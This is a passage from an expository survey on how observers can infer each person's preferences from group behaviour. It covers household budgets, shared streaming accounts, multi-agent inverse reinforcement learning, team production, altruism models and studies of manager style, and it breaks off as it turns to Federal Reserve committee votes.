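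The joint choices of 93.8% of couples were consistent with the collective model. But 88% of couples also passed the stricter test for behaving like a single person, so most couples' choices provided no evidence of two separate sets of preferences.

A harder test checked whether the same two sets of preferences could explain all 33 of a couple's choices, including the 22 that the spouses had made alone. Only 49.9% of couples passed. Some failures reflect ordinary inconsistency, since 14% of wives and 16% of husbands contradicted themselves even when choosing alone. If those failures and the failures on joint choices were independent, about 68% of couples would pass separate tests of the wife's choices, the husband's choices and the joint choices. The gap between 68% and 49.9% suggests that some people's preferences were different when they chose with their spouse, perhaps because they cared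 about how much cash the other received.

The experiment also cast doubt on the common conclusion that mothers care more than fathers about spending on children. Many people had drawn it from earlier studies, which often found that families spent more on children when women had more power. In Nairobi, husbands gave more to the child than their wives did in 31.6% of couples, and wives gave more in 20.6%. A laboratory choice about a few weeks of meals may not represent everything parents do for their children, but it does show what each parent chose without the other.

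Household decisions may be inefficient in other settings. Several studies of West African farms found that families could have grown more by moving labor or fertilizer between the husband's and wife's plots, though later researchers have challenged this conclusion.

### Does it matter which good they use?

In theory, estimates from any assignable good should give the same resource shares, since each person has only one share. Palacios-Lopez, Gaddis and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Intrahousehold allocation of public and private goods*, using unusually detailed records from about 1,000 households in Bangladesh. Interviewers asked who used each item and which rooms people slept in, and weighed the food that went into meals. The researchers then compared each person's recorded share with the estimates from Dunbar and colleagues' method.

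| Basis | Each man | Each woman | Each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual records | 29% | 24% | 19% |
| Estimate from clothing | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Estimate from meat, eggs and dairy | 31% | 23% | 14% |
| Estimate from health spending | 32% | 16% | 24% |

Clothing did well, and Palacios-Lopez and colleagues note that an earlier study in Bangladesh had reached the same conclusion. Judging by health spending, however, a woman seems to receive half as much as a man and less than a child. Estimates based on personal care products give women 30%, slightly more than men. The choice of good therefore also changes estimates of who is poor.

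Sampling error could explain some of these differences, because the recorded averages lie within the 95% confidence intervals of all the estimates in the table. Many families bought no animal products or health care during the period, which makes those estimates imprecise. But the estimate of children's share based on transport spending is too low even allowing for sampling error. Health spending is also an awkward choice in principle, since a sick person's medical bills may rise for reasons that have little to do with her share of the family's money.

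Even the estimates based on clothing were more accurate for averages than for individual households. They varied less than the recorded shares, so the method missed many of the women who received unusually large or small shares. The records are also an imperfect standard, because individualized consumption made up only 42% of the total and the researchers assumed that household members split some shared items equally.

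### When people take turns

A shared streaming account, like a household budget, mixes several people's choices in one record. But if each rating comes from only one person, the task is to work out who gave it, which doesn't require estimating decision weights or a sharing rule.

Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, tried to separate the people sharing an account using only its ratings. They described each film by a list of numbers, which might reflect qualities such as how much action or romance it contains. A person's rating is then roughly a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that represent their tastes. If two people share an account, no single set of weights will fit all its ratings well, but two sets might. Geometrically, each person's ratings lie close to their own flat surface, and the researchers used a method called subspace clustering to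 look for these surfaces.

One version begins by randomly assigning each film rated on a shared account to one of two people. It estimates each person's tastes from their assigned films, moves each film to the person whose tastes better predict its rating, and repeats both steps. Suppose half the action films on an account have high ratings and the rest have low ratings, and the low-rated ones are all similar to romances with high ratings. The method can then distinguish a person who likes pure action from one who likes romance, whereas averaging the ratings would suggest a single viewer with no clear preference.

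The researchers tested the method by merging the ratings of people whose identities they knew. It did better than chance, at the usual significance level, for 41% of 272 real two-person households and 88% of 300 pairs of randomly chosen Netflix users. Strangers may be easier to tell apart than people who live together and have similar tastes. Among accounts the method had flagged as probably shared, it assigned just over 60% of films to the right person, while the worst possible split would score 50%. The method can't name the people it finds without other information.

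Streaming services now commonly offer separate profiles, so viewers can indicate who is watching by choosing one before they start. This works only if they use the profiles, and Zhang and colleagues noted that people kept sharing accounts even when providers let them register secondary ones. Profiles also don't help when a couple chooses a film together, because the choice is a joint one whichever profile they use.

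## What can be inferred when each member's actions are visible?

Some records show what each member of a group did. A badge reader logs who entered a building, and a code repository lists who changed each file. An observer with such records doesn't have to reconstruct the group's decision rule. But each member's actions still depend on what she expects the others to do, as well as on her own values.

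Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a separate reward function for each person from records of everyone's actions. In the hunting game that Shum and colleagues used, participants knew what each catch was worth and inferred who was working together. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning would instead try to infer how much each hunter values each catch.

### From actions to rewards

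The usual model is a Markov game. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it with these parts:

- States, which are the situations the group can be in.
- Joint actions, which consist of one action from each agent at the same moment.
- Transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a joint action.
- One reward function per agent, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions, not just her own.
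- A discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The observer also needs an assumption about how the agents respond to one another, which game theorists call a solution concept. The most common is Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only her own behavior. The inference then goes as follows:

1. Count how often each agent takes each action in each state. This gives an estimate of her strategy.
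2. Count which states follow each joint action.
3. Pick one agent and treat the others' strategies as a fixed part of her surroundings, so that she faces an ordinary problem for a single decision maker.
4. Find the reward functions under which her own strategy does at least as well in the long run as any other.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other agents.

### The lecture or the company?

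Mira and Paul work together. Every Thursday there is a lecture and a concert at the same time, and they both always go to the lecture. Suppose Mira enjoys the lecture v points more than the concert, and being at the same event as Paul is worth c points to her. Either number can be negative. Her payoffs are:

| | Paul at the lecture | Paul at the concert |
|---|---|---|
| Mira at the lecture | v + c | v |
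| Mira at the concert | 0 | c |

Since Paul goes to the lecture, Mira's choice is the best one for her whenever v + c is at least zero. Even twenty years of perfect attendance would show only that this condition holds. Mira could love lectures and not care about Paul (v = 5, c = 0), or only want company (v = 0, c = 5). She could prefer the concert but go for Paul's sake (v = −3, c = 5), or enjoy the lecture more without him (v = 5, c = −3). She could also not care where she spends her Thursdays. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that if every outcome is worth zero to everyone, any behavior is an equilibrium.

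Paul never goes to the concert. If he did, these versions of Mira would behave differently, because she would follow him only if c were greater than v.

Conversely, one set of values can lead to several equilibria. If Mira and Paul both want only company, they could just as well meet at the concert every week. An observer who saw one pair of colleagues always at the lecture and another always at the concert might conclude that the pairs had different tastes, when they differed only in where they first happened to go.

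### Keeping every reward that fits

Freihaut and Ramponi study the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed behavior is an equilibrium. Their example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If an observer sees both hunting stag, she learns only that neither would gain by being the only one to switch to hare. Beyond that, the payoffs for outcomes that didn't occur could be anything.

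One game in the set makes hunting stag better for each hunter whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. In another, two hunters who both chase hares lose 10 points each, and it is also an equilibrium for one to hunt stag while the other hunts hare. Both games explain what the observer saw, but she would make quite different predictions about new circumstances depending on which one she used. Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter definition, which keeps only rewards that fit all the equilibria of the original game. But an observer who has seen one equilibrium usually doesn't know the others, and computing even one can be intractable.

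Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that estimating the feasible set from a limited record can be impossible if the players are at an exact equilibrium. If Mira never goes to the concert, v + c can be any number from zero up. If she goes once in a million weeks, v + c must be exactly zero, because someone at an exact equilibrium never picks the worse option. An observer with a finite record can't distinguish "never" from "almost never", and so can't tell which set is right.

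The problem becomes solvable if the observer assumes that people take each of their available actions with at least some minimum frequency, or that they may choose options slightly worse than their best one. The smaller the shortfall she allows, the more observations she needs.

### The assumption about how people respond

Suppose now that Mira and Paul each go to the lecture 90% of the time, choosing independently. If Paul goes with probability q, the lecture is worth v + cq to Mira on average and the concert is worth c(1 − q). The difference is v + c(2q − 1), which is v + 0.8c when q = 0.9.

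Under exact Nash equilibrium, someone who sometimes picks each option must be indifferent between them, so v + 0.8c = 0. Many researchers instead assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often but not always. Rawat and Rust explain that even a person who always picks her best option can look random to an observer who sees only part of what she sees. With the same formula that developers use for comparisons between two answers, the probability p that Mira goes to the lecture satisfies

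ln(p/(1 − p)) = v + c(2q − 1)

The left-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2, so v + 0.8c = 2.2. From the same attendance record, an observer could therefore infer either that Mira has no reason to prefer the lecture or that she has a fairly strong one, depending on the assumption. If the observer assumes the two are maximizing their combined payoff, Mira may even be worse off at the lecture and go because Paul likes having her there.

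According to Goktas and colleagues, earlier methods assumed either Nash equilibrium, quantal responses, full cooperation, or correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates people's choices. *S Equilibrium* (2023) says there is overwhelming laboratory evidence that people do not play Nash equilibrium. It also gives an example of a game in which none of the usual quantal response models fits people's choices.

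A method can also predict well without identifying what anyone values. Goktas and colleagues forecast prices in Spanish electricity markets better with their method than with a standard statistical one. They call the fitted model a simulacrum because it reproduces the observed data without necessarily matching the equilibrium that produced them.

Even if quantal response is the right assumption, v + 0.8c = 2.2 is one equation with two unknowns, so Mira may like the lecture (v = 2.2, c = 0) or only want company (v = 0, c = 2.75). Freihaut and Ramponi show that, in general, an agent's choices reveal only the reward of each of her actions averaged over what the others do.

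Extra structure can supply more equations for inferring rewards. In one stag hunt, two hunters have identical payoffs, but the more consistent one hunts stag 89% of the time and the other 78%. An observer who knows how consistent each hunter is can work out that stag is worth 3 points more than hare when the partner hunts stag, and that hare is worth about 1 point more than stag when the partner hunts hare. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which competitive games provide enough independent equations to determine the rewards, and keeps the whole set of feasible rewards when they do not.

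Freihaut and Ramponi also show that the rewards can be recovered, up to a constant, if the players' interests are exactly opposed and each reward is the sum of a part that depends on the player's own action and a part that depends on her opponent's. The second condition would rule out any wish for company, which depends on both players' actions in combination.

Random choice doesn't always produce a single equilibrium, although they introduce it partly to guarantee one. If Mira and Paul both have v = 0 and c = 2.75, they are in equilibrium when both go to the lecture 90% of the time, but also when both go 50% or 10% of the time. An observer who knew their values perfectly would still not know how likely they are to go next Thursday.

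### Changing what the others do

Paul could settle the question by changing his own behavior. Suppose he tells Mira that he will toss a coin to decide where to go. Then q is 0.5, the company term disappears and her choices depend only on v. If she still goes to the lecture 90% of the time, she likes the lecture. If she goes half the time, she was there for Paul. (Watching her with other colleagues could help for a similar reason.)

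Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, turn this idea into a general method. They consider a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who knows the strategy and responds to it, with some randomness. The leader needs to estimate the follower's rewards only accurately enough to predict those responses and choose a strategy that does almost as well as the best one available.

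Bergerault and colleagues prove that passive watching may not be enough even for this. In some games, if the leader always plays the same strategy, no method can reliably bring her loss below a certain level, however many responses she sees. Their method chooses each new strategy to reveal as much as possible about the rewards that are still uncertain. After K interactions, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many interactions halve it. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

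In simulated wildlife patrols, a ranger used the method to learn what poachers want by varying where she patrolled. Averaged over 50 runs, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some of them used data from an equilibrium computed in advance. The guarantee covers only one-shot games between two players, where the leader already knows which features of the outcome might matter to the follower. It also requires a warm-up phase whose length can grow exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards and the consistency of the follower's choices.

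Changes in behavior over time can be informative even without deliberate experiments. To reconstruct an unknown incentive scheme, such as a platform's bonus rules, *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses the way people adjust their behavior while they are still learning which actions have high payoffs. Equilibrium-based methods discard this information. An and Du warn that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning confuses people's preferences with payoffs that a scheme imposes on them. If Mira's employer rewards staff for attending lectures, for example, v includes the bonus. But An and Du's method would mistake Mira's enjoyment for a bonus, because every payoff in their model comes from the scheme.

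### Separating wants from expectations

Mira may go to the lecture because she expects to find Paul there. If she is wrong, an observer who knows only where Paul went will misunderstand her choice. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) therefore represents expectations and preferences separately. Its method describes each state by a list of features and gives each agent her own weights for them. For each action an agent could take, it averages the long-run consequences over what she expects the others to do. It then looks for weights that make her actual choices more probable than the alternatives. The method needs only a fixed set of recordings, not a simulator or further experiments.

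Zhang and colleagues look for a representative profile, meaning one reward function per agent that is compatible with the behavior, but don't claim that it is the one true set of rewards. They assume that each agent correctly anticipates how the others tend to behave, rather than measuring expectations directly. The model can represent Mira's mistaken belief about Paul, but the current method would not detect it.

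In simulations, the researchers knew the true rewards and could compare them with the inferred ones. When agents could move freely in any direction, the correlation between the two was 0.83 in a cooperative game where two agents had to cover two landmarks. It was about 0.65 in a game where agents could collect small gems alone or a valuable one together. In a competitive game, it was 0.72 for an agent trying to reach a target but only 0.34 for the opponent trying to stop it. The policies learned for the gem game scored higher than the experts they imitated (3.98 points against 3.34), even though the inferred rewards were only roughly right. Successful imitation is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred the experts' rewards correctly.

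Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to five pairs of mice, a real case of the lecture problem. The mice in a pair received a reward only if both went to the same zone, and in each pair one came to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on where they were, while the followers' depended more on being close to their partner. The difference between leaders and followers at close range was statistically significant (p = 0.026), though the sample was only five pairs.

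The researchers let the inferred rewards depend only on the two mice's positions and the distance between them, so the method could not have detected any other motive. A mouse also got nothing unless its partner was there too, so a follower may have stayed close to get the actual reward rather than because it valued company. The method would classify this as a preference for closeness, but under the definition of values used here, it is partly a belief about how to get the reward.

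### The average member and the population's average

Modeling every interaction becomes impractical when hundreds of people are involved, so researchers often use a mean-field game, in which each agent responds to the distribution of what everyone is doing instead of to particular individuals. In 2018, Jiachen Yang and colleagues proposed treating the population as one decision maker that maximizes its average reward, and inferring that average reward. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is valid only if the agents fully cooperate.

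To see what can go wrong, suppose everyone in a large office stays late. Each person loses 2 points by staying, but looks more committed compared with her colleagues. Her standing in points is 3 times the difference between her own attendance (1 or 0) and the share of staff who stay. Whatever the others do, staying adds 3 points of standing and takes away 2, so she stays. But when everyone stays, nobody stands out and each person ends up with −2 points, whereas each would have 0 if they all went home.

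An observer who assumes that the staff are maximizing their average reward must conclude that they are better off all staying late, which rules out their true values. An observer using an individual-level method instead looks for a reward that makes staying late each person's best response when everyone else stays. The true values meet this condition, but so does enjoying evening work, so the observer would still need other evidence to choose between them.

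Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in five simulated populations of 100 agents. After inferring rewards, they changed the rules of each environment and calculated what behavior would be best for the population under the inferred rewards and under the true ones. The table shows how far these two behaviors differed, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Simulated population | Did the agents cooperate? | Error with individual rewards | Error with the population's average |
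|---|---|---|---|
| Firms investing in quality | No | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Computers exposed to malware | No | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | No | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus infection | Yes | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Choosing left or right | Yes | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Individual-level inference was much more accurate in two of the three populations with conflicting interests, but in rock-paper-scissors the difference was within the variation between runs. The resulting payoffs differed less than the behavior did. Among the investing firms, for instance, they were −35.5 and −35.9, compared with −35.1 using the true rewards. Individual-level inference also needed less data when agents cooperated, since one run provides 100 individual histories but only one history of the population.

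These models usually assume that all agents have the same reward function, so the method recovers the values of a typical member, not those of Mira. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption by inferring hidden types, such as taxi drivers who prefer different kinds of trips. But it models each type as a separate population with its own game, while people with different values usually work together in the same office.

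Recent work has mostly extended the mathematics. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) seeks the individual reward that explains an observed equilibrium. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) covers agents who care about their long-run average reward instead of discounting the future. It assumes that the population has settled into a stable equilibrium and that the observer already knows its long-run statistics. The method is tested on simulated malware and consumer choice. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) covers populations that cooperate. It describes this case as unexplored, although the 2018 method already assumed cooperation.

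### What an office doesn't record

These methods need many repetitions of similar situations. Bergerault and colleagues used 1,600 poacher actions in one test, and Zhang and colleagues' simulated games supplied between 500 and 4,000 episodes each. Two coworkers who make one choice a week would take more than 30 years to reach 1,600, and their values would probably change in that time. Larger groups are harder because the number of observations that Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee requires grows with the number of possible joint actions. Five coworkers with four options each have 1,024 possible joint actions in every situation.

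An attendance list for the lecture also leaves out the options and beliefs behind each choice. It doesn't show that the concert was an option, whether Paul had told Mira he was coming, or whether their manager had asked them both to go.

Colleagues also talk to each other, but most of these models assume that people choose independently once they know the situation. An observer can sometimes check that assumption. If Mira and Paul each went to the lecture on 90% of Thursdays and chose independently, they would be at the same event 82% of the time. If they are together every week, they are probably coordinating, or somebody else is deciding for both of them.

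Knowing who chose first can make up for some of the missing information. Suppose a timed sign-up sheet shows that Paul always signs up first, where Mira can see his choice. If she picks the lecture 90% of the time when he has picked it, then v + c = 2.2. If she picks the lecture only 10% of the time when he has picked the concert, then v − c = −2.2. Together these give v = 0 and c = 2.2, so Mira is choosing for Paul's company.

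## What do changes in membership reveal?

An observer who can't tell whether Mira likes the lecture or Paul's company can learn more if Paul changes his habits or Mira gets a different colleague. People join teams, leave them, and sometimes die in office, and each change replaces one person's contribution to the joint outcome with someone else's.

Suppose A and B together produce 10 units a week, A and C produce 8, and B and C produce 6. If each total is the sum of two contributions, the three totals add up to 24 and count everyone twice, so A, B and C contribute 12 between them. B and C produce 6 without A, so A contributes the other 6. The same subtraction gives 4 for B and 2 for C. The total for A and B alone wouldn't show how much each contributes, however many weeks they worked together, because 10 could be 6 and 4 or 1 and 9.

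The calculation uses all three totals to find three contributions, leaving no data to check whether contributions add up. Suppose A contributes 5, B and C contribute 3 each, and A and B produce another 2 by working well together. The totals are still 10, 8 and 6, but B now contributes no more than C. Economists call the extra 2 a complementarity. To detect it, the observer needs other combinations, such as B working alone, who would produce 4 if contributions add up but 3 in this example.

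Who works with whom also matters. If every pair consists of an engineer and a salesperson, the observer can add 1 to every engineer's contribution and subtract 1 from every salesperson's without changing any total. Swapping partners then shows which engineer contributes more, but not how much any engineer contributes.

### Economists and inventors

Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, extends this calculation to thousands of people whose teams overlap. In the additive version, a team of n people produces

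output = sₙ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ) + ε

Each α is one member's contribution, sₙ adjusts for the size of the team, and ε covers everything else, including luck. The calculation can start with people who sometimes work alone. In Bonhomme's illustration, workers 3 and 5 each produce something alone, which reveals their contributions, apart from luck. Worker 3 also works with worker 4, so subtracting worker 3's contribution gives worker 4's. A team of 2, 4 and 5 then gives worker 2's, and a team of 1 and 2 gives worker 1's. If two people always work together, their individual contributions can't be separated, however many others join them.

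Bonhomme applied the model to 6,509 economists who each published at least five articles between 1995 and 1999, measuring output by the quality of the journal. The estimate of s₂ was 0.67, so two equally good co-authors produce 2 × 0.67 = 1.34 times what either would produce alone. Differences between authors accounted for about a third of the variation in output for single-author articles, 19% for articles with two authors and 14% for those with three. The tendency of strong authors to work together accounted for another 17% with two authors and 20% with three. Among inventors of computer and communications patents, with citations as the measure of output, individual differences accounted for 38% of the variation for patents with one inventor, 32% with two and 19% with three. In both fields, at least half of the variation came from neither individual differences nor the tendency of strong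 collaborators to work together.

Estimates for individuals are noisy because so much luck is involved. Half the economists had written eight articles or fewer, so a lucky run can make someone look more talented than they are. Before Bonhomme corrected for this, the estimates overstated the role of individual differences in two-author articles by 69%. An employer who used the raw estimates to rank staff would be ranking them partly by luck.

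The nonlinear version allows for complementarity by sorting people into a few types and estimating what each combination produces. People who publish several times alone reveal what each type's solo work looks like. Pairs who have published both alone and together then reveal what the types produce in combination. With four types of economist, the average journal quality was:

| Author's type | Alone | With type 1 | With type 2 | With type 3 | With type 4 |
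|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 2.44 | 11.27 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 1.61 | 3.81 | 10.12 |
| 4 | 14.94 | 11.27 | 4.07 | 10.12 | 23.34 |

Types 1 and 2 do similar work alone, so the additive model predicts a score of about 10.5 for either with a type 4 co-author. The nonlinear estimates are 11.27 for type 1 and 4.07 for type 2. Such interactions between co-author types explain only about 2% of the overall variation among two-author articles. The additive model therefore does reasonably well on average, but it can be badly wrong about a particular pair.

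These estimates also depend on assumptions about how teams form. When Bonhomme modeled who works with whom as well as what they produce, the share of variation due to individual differences fell from 30% to 9% for two-inventor patents. When the same model was applied to economists, almost no articles had both a type 1 and a type 4 author, so the estimated benefit of pairing them is hard to trust.

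None of this shows what anyone wanted. An economist with a high α tends to publish in better journals, whether she cares about prestige, loves the subject or needs tenure.

### Does she like tidying, or is she helping?

Changes in membership can also help an observer infer values if she can see what each person does. Suppose Mira shares a workshop with Paul and can start the day by tidying it or doing her own work. Apart from any benefit to Paul, tidying is worth t points more to her than her own work. Paul gains 4 points from a tidy workshop, and Mira gives his gain a weight of λ, so tidying is worth t + 4λ more to her. If she tidies 88% of the time, the usual formula for noisy choices gives t + 4λ = 2. She may simply enjoy tidying (t = 2, λ = 0) or do it for Paul (t = 0, λ = 0.5). She may even enjoy it enough to do it despite disliking that it helps him (t = 6, λ = −1).

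Now Lena takes Paul's place. She gains only 1 point from a tidy workshop, and Mira tidies 62% of the time, so t + λ = 0.5. The two equations give λ = 0.5 and t = 0, which means Mira was helping. If Lena had gained as much as Paul, the second equation would have been the same as the first.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a general version in which nobody knows the colleagues' gains beforehand either. In a group of n agents, the reward that guides agent i is

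Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) × Σ rₖ(s, aₖ)

where s is the state, a lists everyone's actions and the sum covers the other members. Each agent's intrinsic reward r depends on the state and her own action, so Mira can affect Paul's only by changing the situation he will face, as tidying does. At λ = 0 she ignores other people's rewards. At λ = 1 she counts their average reward as much as her own, and at λ = −1 she counts it equally heavily against. The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each has the same λ towards everybody.

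Even an observer who knew every λ couldn't recover the intrinsic rewards from one group. Suppose Mira got a bonus of 5 each time she entered some state and lost the same amount on leaving, adjusted for discounting. Her behavior would stay the same, so the observer couldn't use it to rule out the bonus. But with a different partner, the same action may lead to different states. A bonus that cancels out when she works with Paul would then change what she does with Lena.

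The paper's rank condition states how different the groups must be. Let Tₐ be the matrix of probabilities of each next state when Mira takes action a and her first group behaves as usual, and let T′ₐ be the same for her second group. With I as the identity matrix and γ as the discount factor, the observer stacks one row of blocks for each action:

[ I − γTₐ   I − γT′ₐ ]

If there are S states, this matrix must have rank 2S − 1. Each state has a value for Mira in each group, which makes 2S unknowns, and the rank condition means that her actions determine all but one of them. The last one doesn't matter, because adding the same constant to all her rewards never changes what she does. With ten states, the rank must be 19, but if Paul and Lena behaved identically, the two halves of the matrix would be the same and its rank could be at most 10.

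Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if every agent appears in two groups that meet this condition, the observer can determine each λ exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. Raising Mira's λ would change her incentives by a different amount with each partner, so no single adjustment to her own intrinsic reward could hide the change. Rescaling her partners' rewards to hide it would conflict with the partners' own behavior. Observing one more person than the group size can be enough. For pairs, that means three people observed as AB, AC and BC, as in the production example.

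The theorem needs some exceptions. If every λ is −1, an equal amount added to everyone's intrinsic reward in one state cancels out of the formula, so no choice of groups can reveal it. If Mira's partners don't care what happens, an observer can't tell whether she would have helped them.

The paper also states that a quantal response equilibrium, where choices are noisy, is unique for given rewards, but in general games that requires enough randomness. When Mira and Paul wanted only each other's company at the lecture or the concert, and company was worth 2.75 points, they had three equilibria. They would have only one if company were worth 2 points or less. The proof of the theorem still holds, because it uses only the formula that links an agent's choices to her rewards. But multiple equilibria are a problem for one of the paper's two inference methods, which tests each candidate set of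 rewards by computing its equilibrium.

### Random games and a difficult kitchen

The other method first estimates how each agent behaves in each group, then looks for rewards under which that behavior is close to a noisy best response to the other agents' behavior. This avoids computing equilibria.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested both methods on randomly generated games with 512 states, in which four agents played in groups of three. Each method had 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four possible groups. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the two-step method's error in estimating altruism was 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with four. The equilibrium method's error was surprisingly low with one group, at 0.059, and fell to 0.040 with four. Both methods start from assumptions about which rewards are likely, and these may have made up for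 some of the missing evidence. The equilibrium method was less reliable in four-player games.

In another test, based on the video game Overcooked, three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One valued delivering soup, one valued cooking it, and one valued both. All were indifferent to their colleagues or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0, and they could block each other's way to the pot. The two-step method's errors were 0.008 for altruism and 0.016 for intrinsic rewards when it used recordings of all three pairs, compared with 0.076 and 0.225 when it used the same amount of data from one pair.

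The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and could be set to any level of altruism. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairs, the remaining human-like chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. An older method, trained on one pair, produced a partner that didn't become more useful as its altruism increased, and sometimes became less so, because the method had inferred the chef's rewards incorrectly. However, the chefs were programs designed to follow the altruism model, so the test doesn't show whether the model describes people.

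### Managers who change firms

When top managers move between firms, researchers can see whether the same policies follow them. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked just over 500 managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American firms. They modeled policies such as debt and acquisitions using differences between firms and years, measurable conditions such as earnings, and a fixed effect for each manager who moved, which is a constant amount attributed to that person at every firm. This method can't estimate an effect for someone who spends the whole period at one firm, because her effect can't be separated from the firm's.

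Adding manager effects to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, from 65% to 72% for dividends and from 39% to 41% for debt. If a manager's first firm had 10 percentage points more debt than the model otherwise predicted, her second firm tended to have about 4 points more. This relationship almost disappeared when Bertrand and Schoar treated managers as if they had joined their second firms three years early, so the policies mostly changed after the managers arrived. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) used the same approach in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* to study firms' exposure to market-wide risks.

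Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that firms don't choose executives at random, and they don't claim to measure managers' causal effects. A board that wants to buy other companies may hire someone who has done it before. It may also wait until she arrives to start buying, and then even the timing test can't distinguish her plan from the board's.

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) looked at chief executives' departures that firms had not chosen. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 firms and used deaths, health problems and, in some tests, normal retirements. It found no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability afterwards. In the published study, firms' policies changed no more than usual after such departures, but they changed unusually strongly after departures the firm may have chosen. These changes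 were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues suggest that new managers affect policy, but in ways the board anticipates when it hires them. They also conclude that managers don't carry a style from one employer to the next.

The statistical evidence for manager effects has problems too. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and generally found weaker effects. When they randomly reassigned managers' periods at their firms, the fictional careers generally had effects as strong as the real ones. One likely reason is that firms' policies drift over time, so almost any label attached to a run of years will seem to explain some of the variation. This seriously weakens the evidence from gains in explained variation, but it bears less directly on the link between a manager's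 first and second firm.

Chief executives may still differ in their effect on firms. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023, revised 2026) examined 152 sudden deaths separately from 297 that followed an illness. Average operating performance barely changed after the sudden deaths, but the changes at individual firms were unusually large in both directions. Share prices fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. On average, they fell by 5.9% when a young founder died and rose by 7.0% when an old one did. Investors' reactions also predicted which firms would later do better or worse.

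Earlier work had combined sudden deaths with expected ones. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual changes in performance after the expected deaths. But a death reveals only the difference between a chief executive and her successor. If the board replaces a cautious executive with an equally cautious one, the firm's policies may stay the same no matter how much influence each had.

Even when a manager does change how a firm behaves, the change may not reflect the manager's values. Bertrand and Schoar leave open whether the effect comes from preferences, skills or opinions. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos use a theoretical model to show that small differences in managers' expertise can produce very different firms in complex environments, because of how managers divide their limited attention. For example, a manager who keeps buying companies may do so because they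 are good at judging deals, not because they want to run a bigger firm.

### Why was she in that group?

Suppose A, B and C are in fact equally good and contribute 4 each. A and B have an easy project, which adds 2 to their output, while B and C have a hard one, which subtracts 2 from theirs. The pairs again produce 10, 8 and 6. If pairs got their projects at random, these differences would average out over many weeks, but they won't if A and B always choose the easy ones. Bonhomme has to assume that this doesn't happen. The model allows good people to seek each other out, but it assumes that advance knowledge of a project's promise doesn't affect who joins the team.

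An organization could avoid this problem by assigning people and projects at random. Sudden deaths are nearly random departures, but the board still chooses the successor.

Even under random assignment, people could behave differently depending on who they are with. The team model gives each person the same α in every team, and the altruism model gives her the same λ towards everyone. But Mira may be fond of Paul. If she enjoys tidying slightly (t = 0.5), gives Paul's gain a weight of 0.375 and doesn't care about Lena's, she will tidy 88% of the time with Paul and 62% with Lena, the same rates as before. The observer who concluded from those rates that she was equally kind to both and got nothing out of tidying would be wrong about her kindness and her enjoyment.

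Adding colleagues wouldn't settle this, because each one adds both an equation and an unknown weight. Observing Mira when nobody else will be using the workshop would be more useful. If she tidies half the time, she is indifferent to tidying and was helping both colleagues. If she still tidies 62% of the time, she was helping only Paul.

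## What did the members of a consensus committee want?

Committee members affect one another's votes, much as Mira's colleagues affect how she starts her day. To see how far a vote differs from what a member would have chosen alone, an observer needs a committee that records what its members say as well as how they vote. The best-studied example is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets short-term interest rates in the United States. It normally has 12 voters: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board (one of whom is the chair), the president of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, and four of the other 11 regional bank presidents, who take turns. The presidents who aren't voting that year also attend and speak. The committee publishes detailed records of its discussions after a delay, so researchers can compare what members said with how they voted and what the committee decided.

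### Arguing one way and voting another

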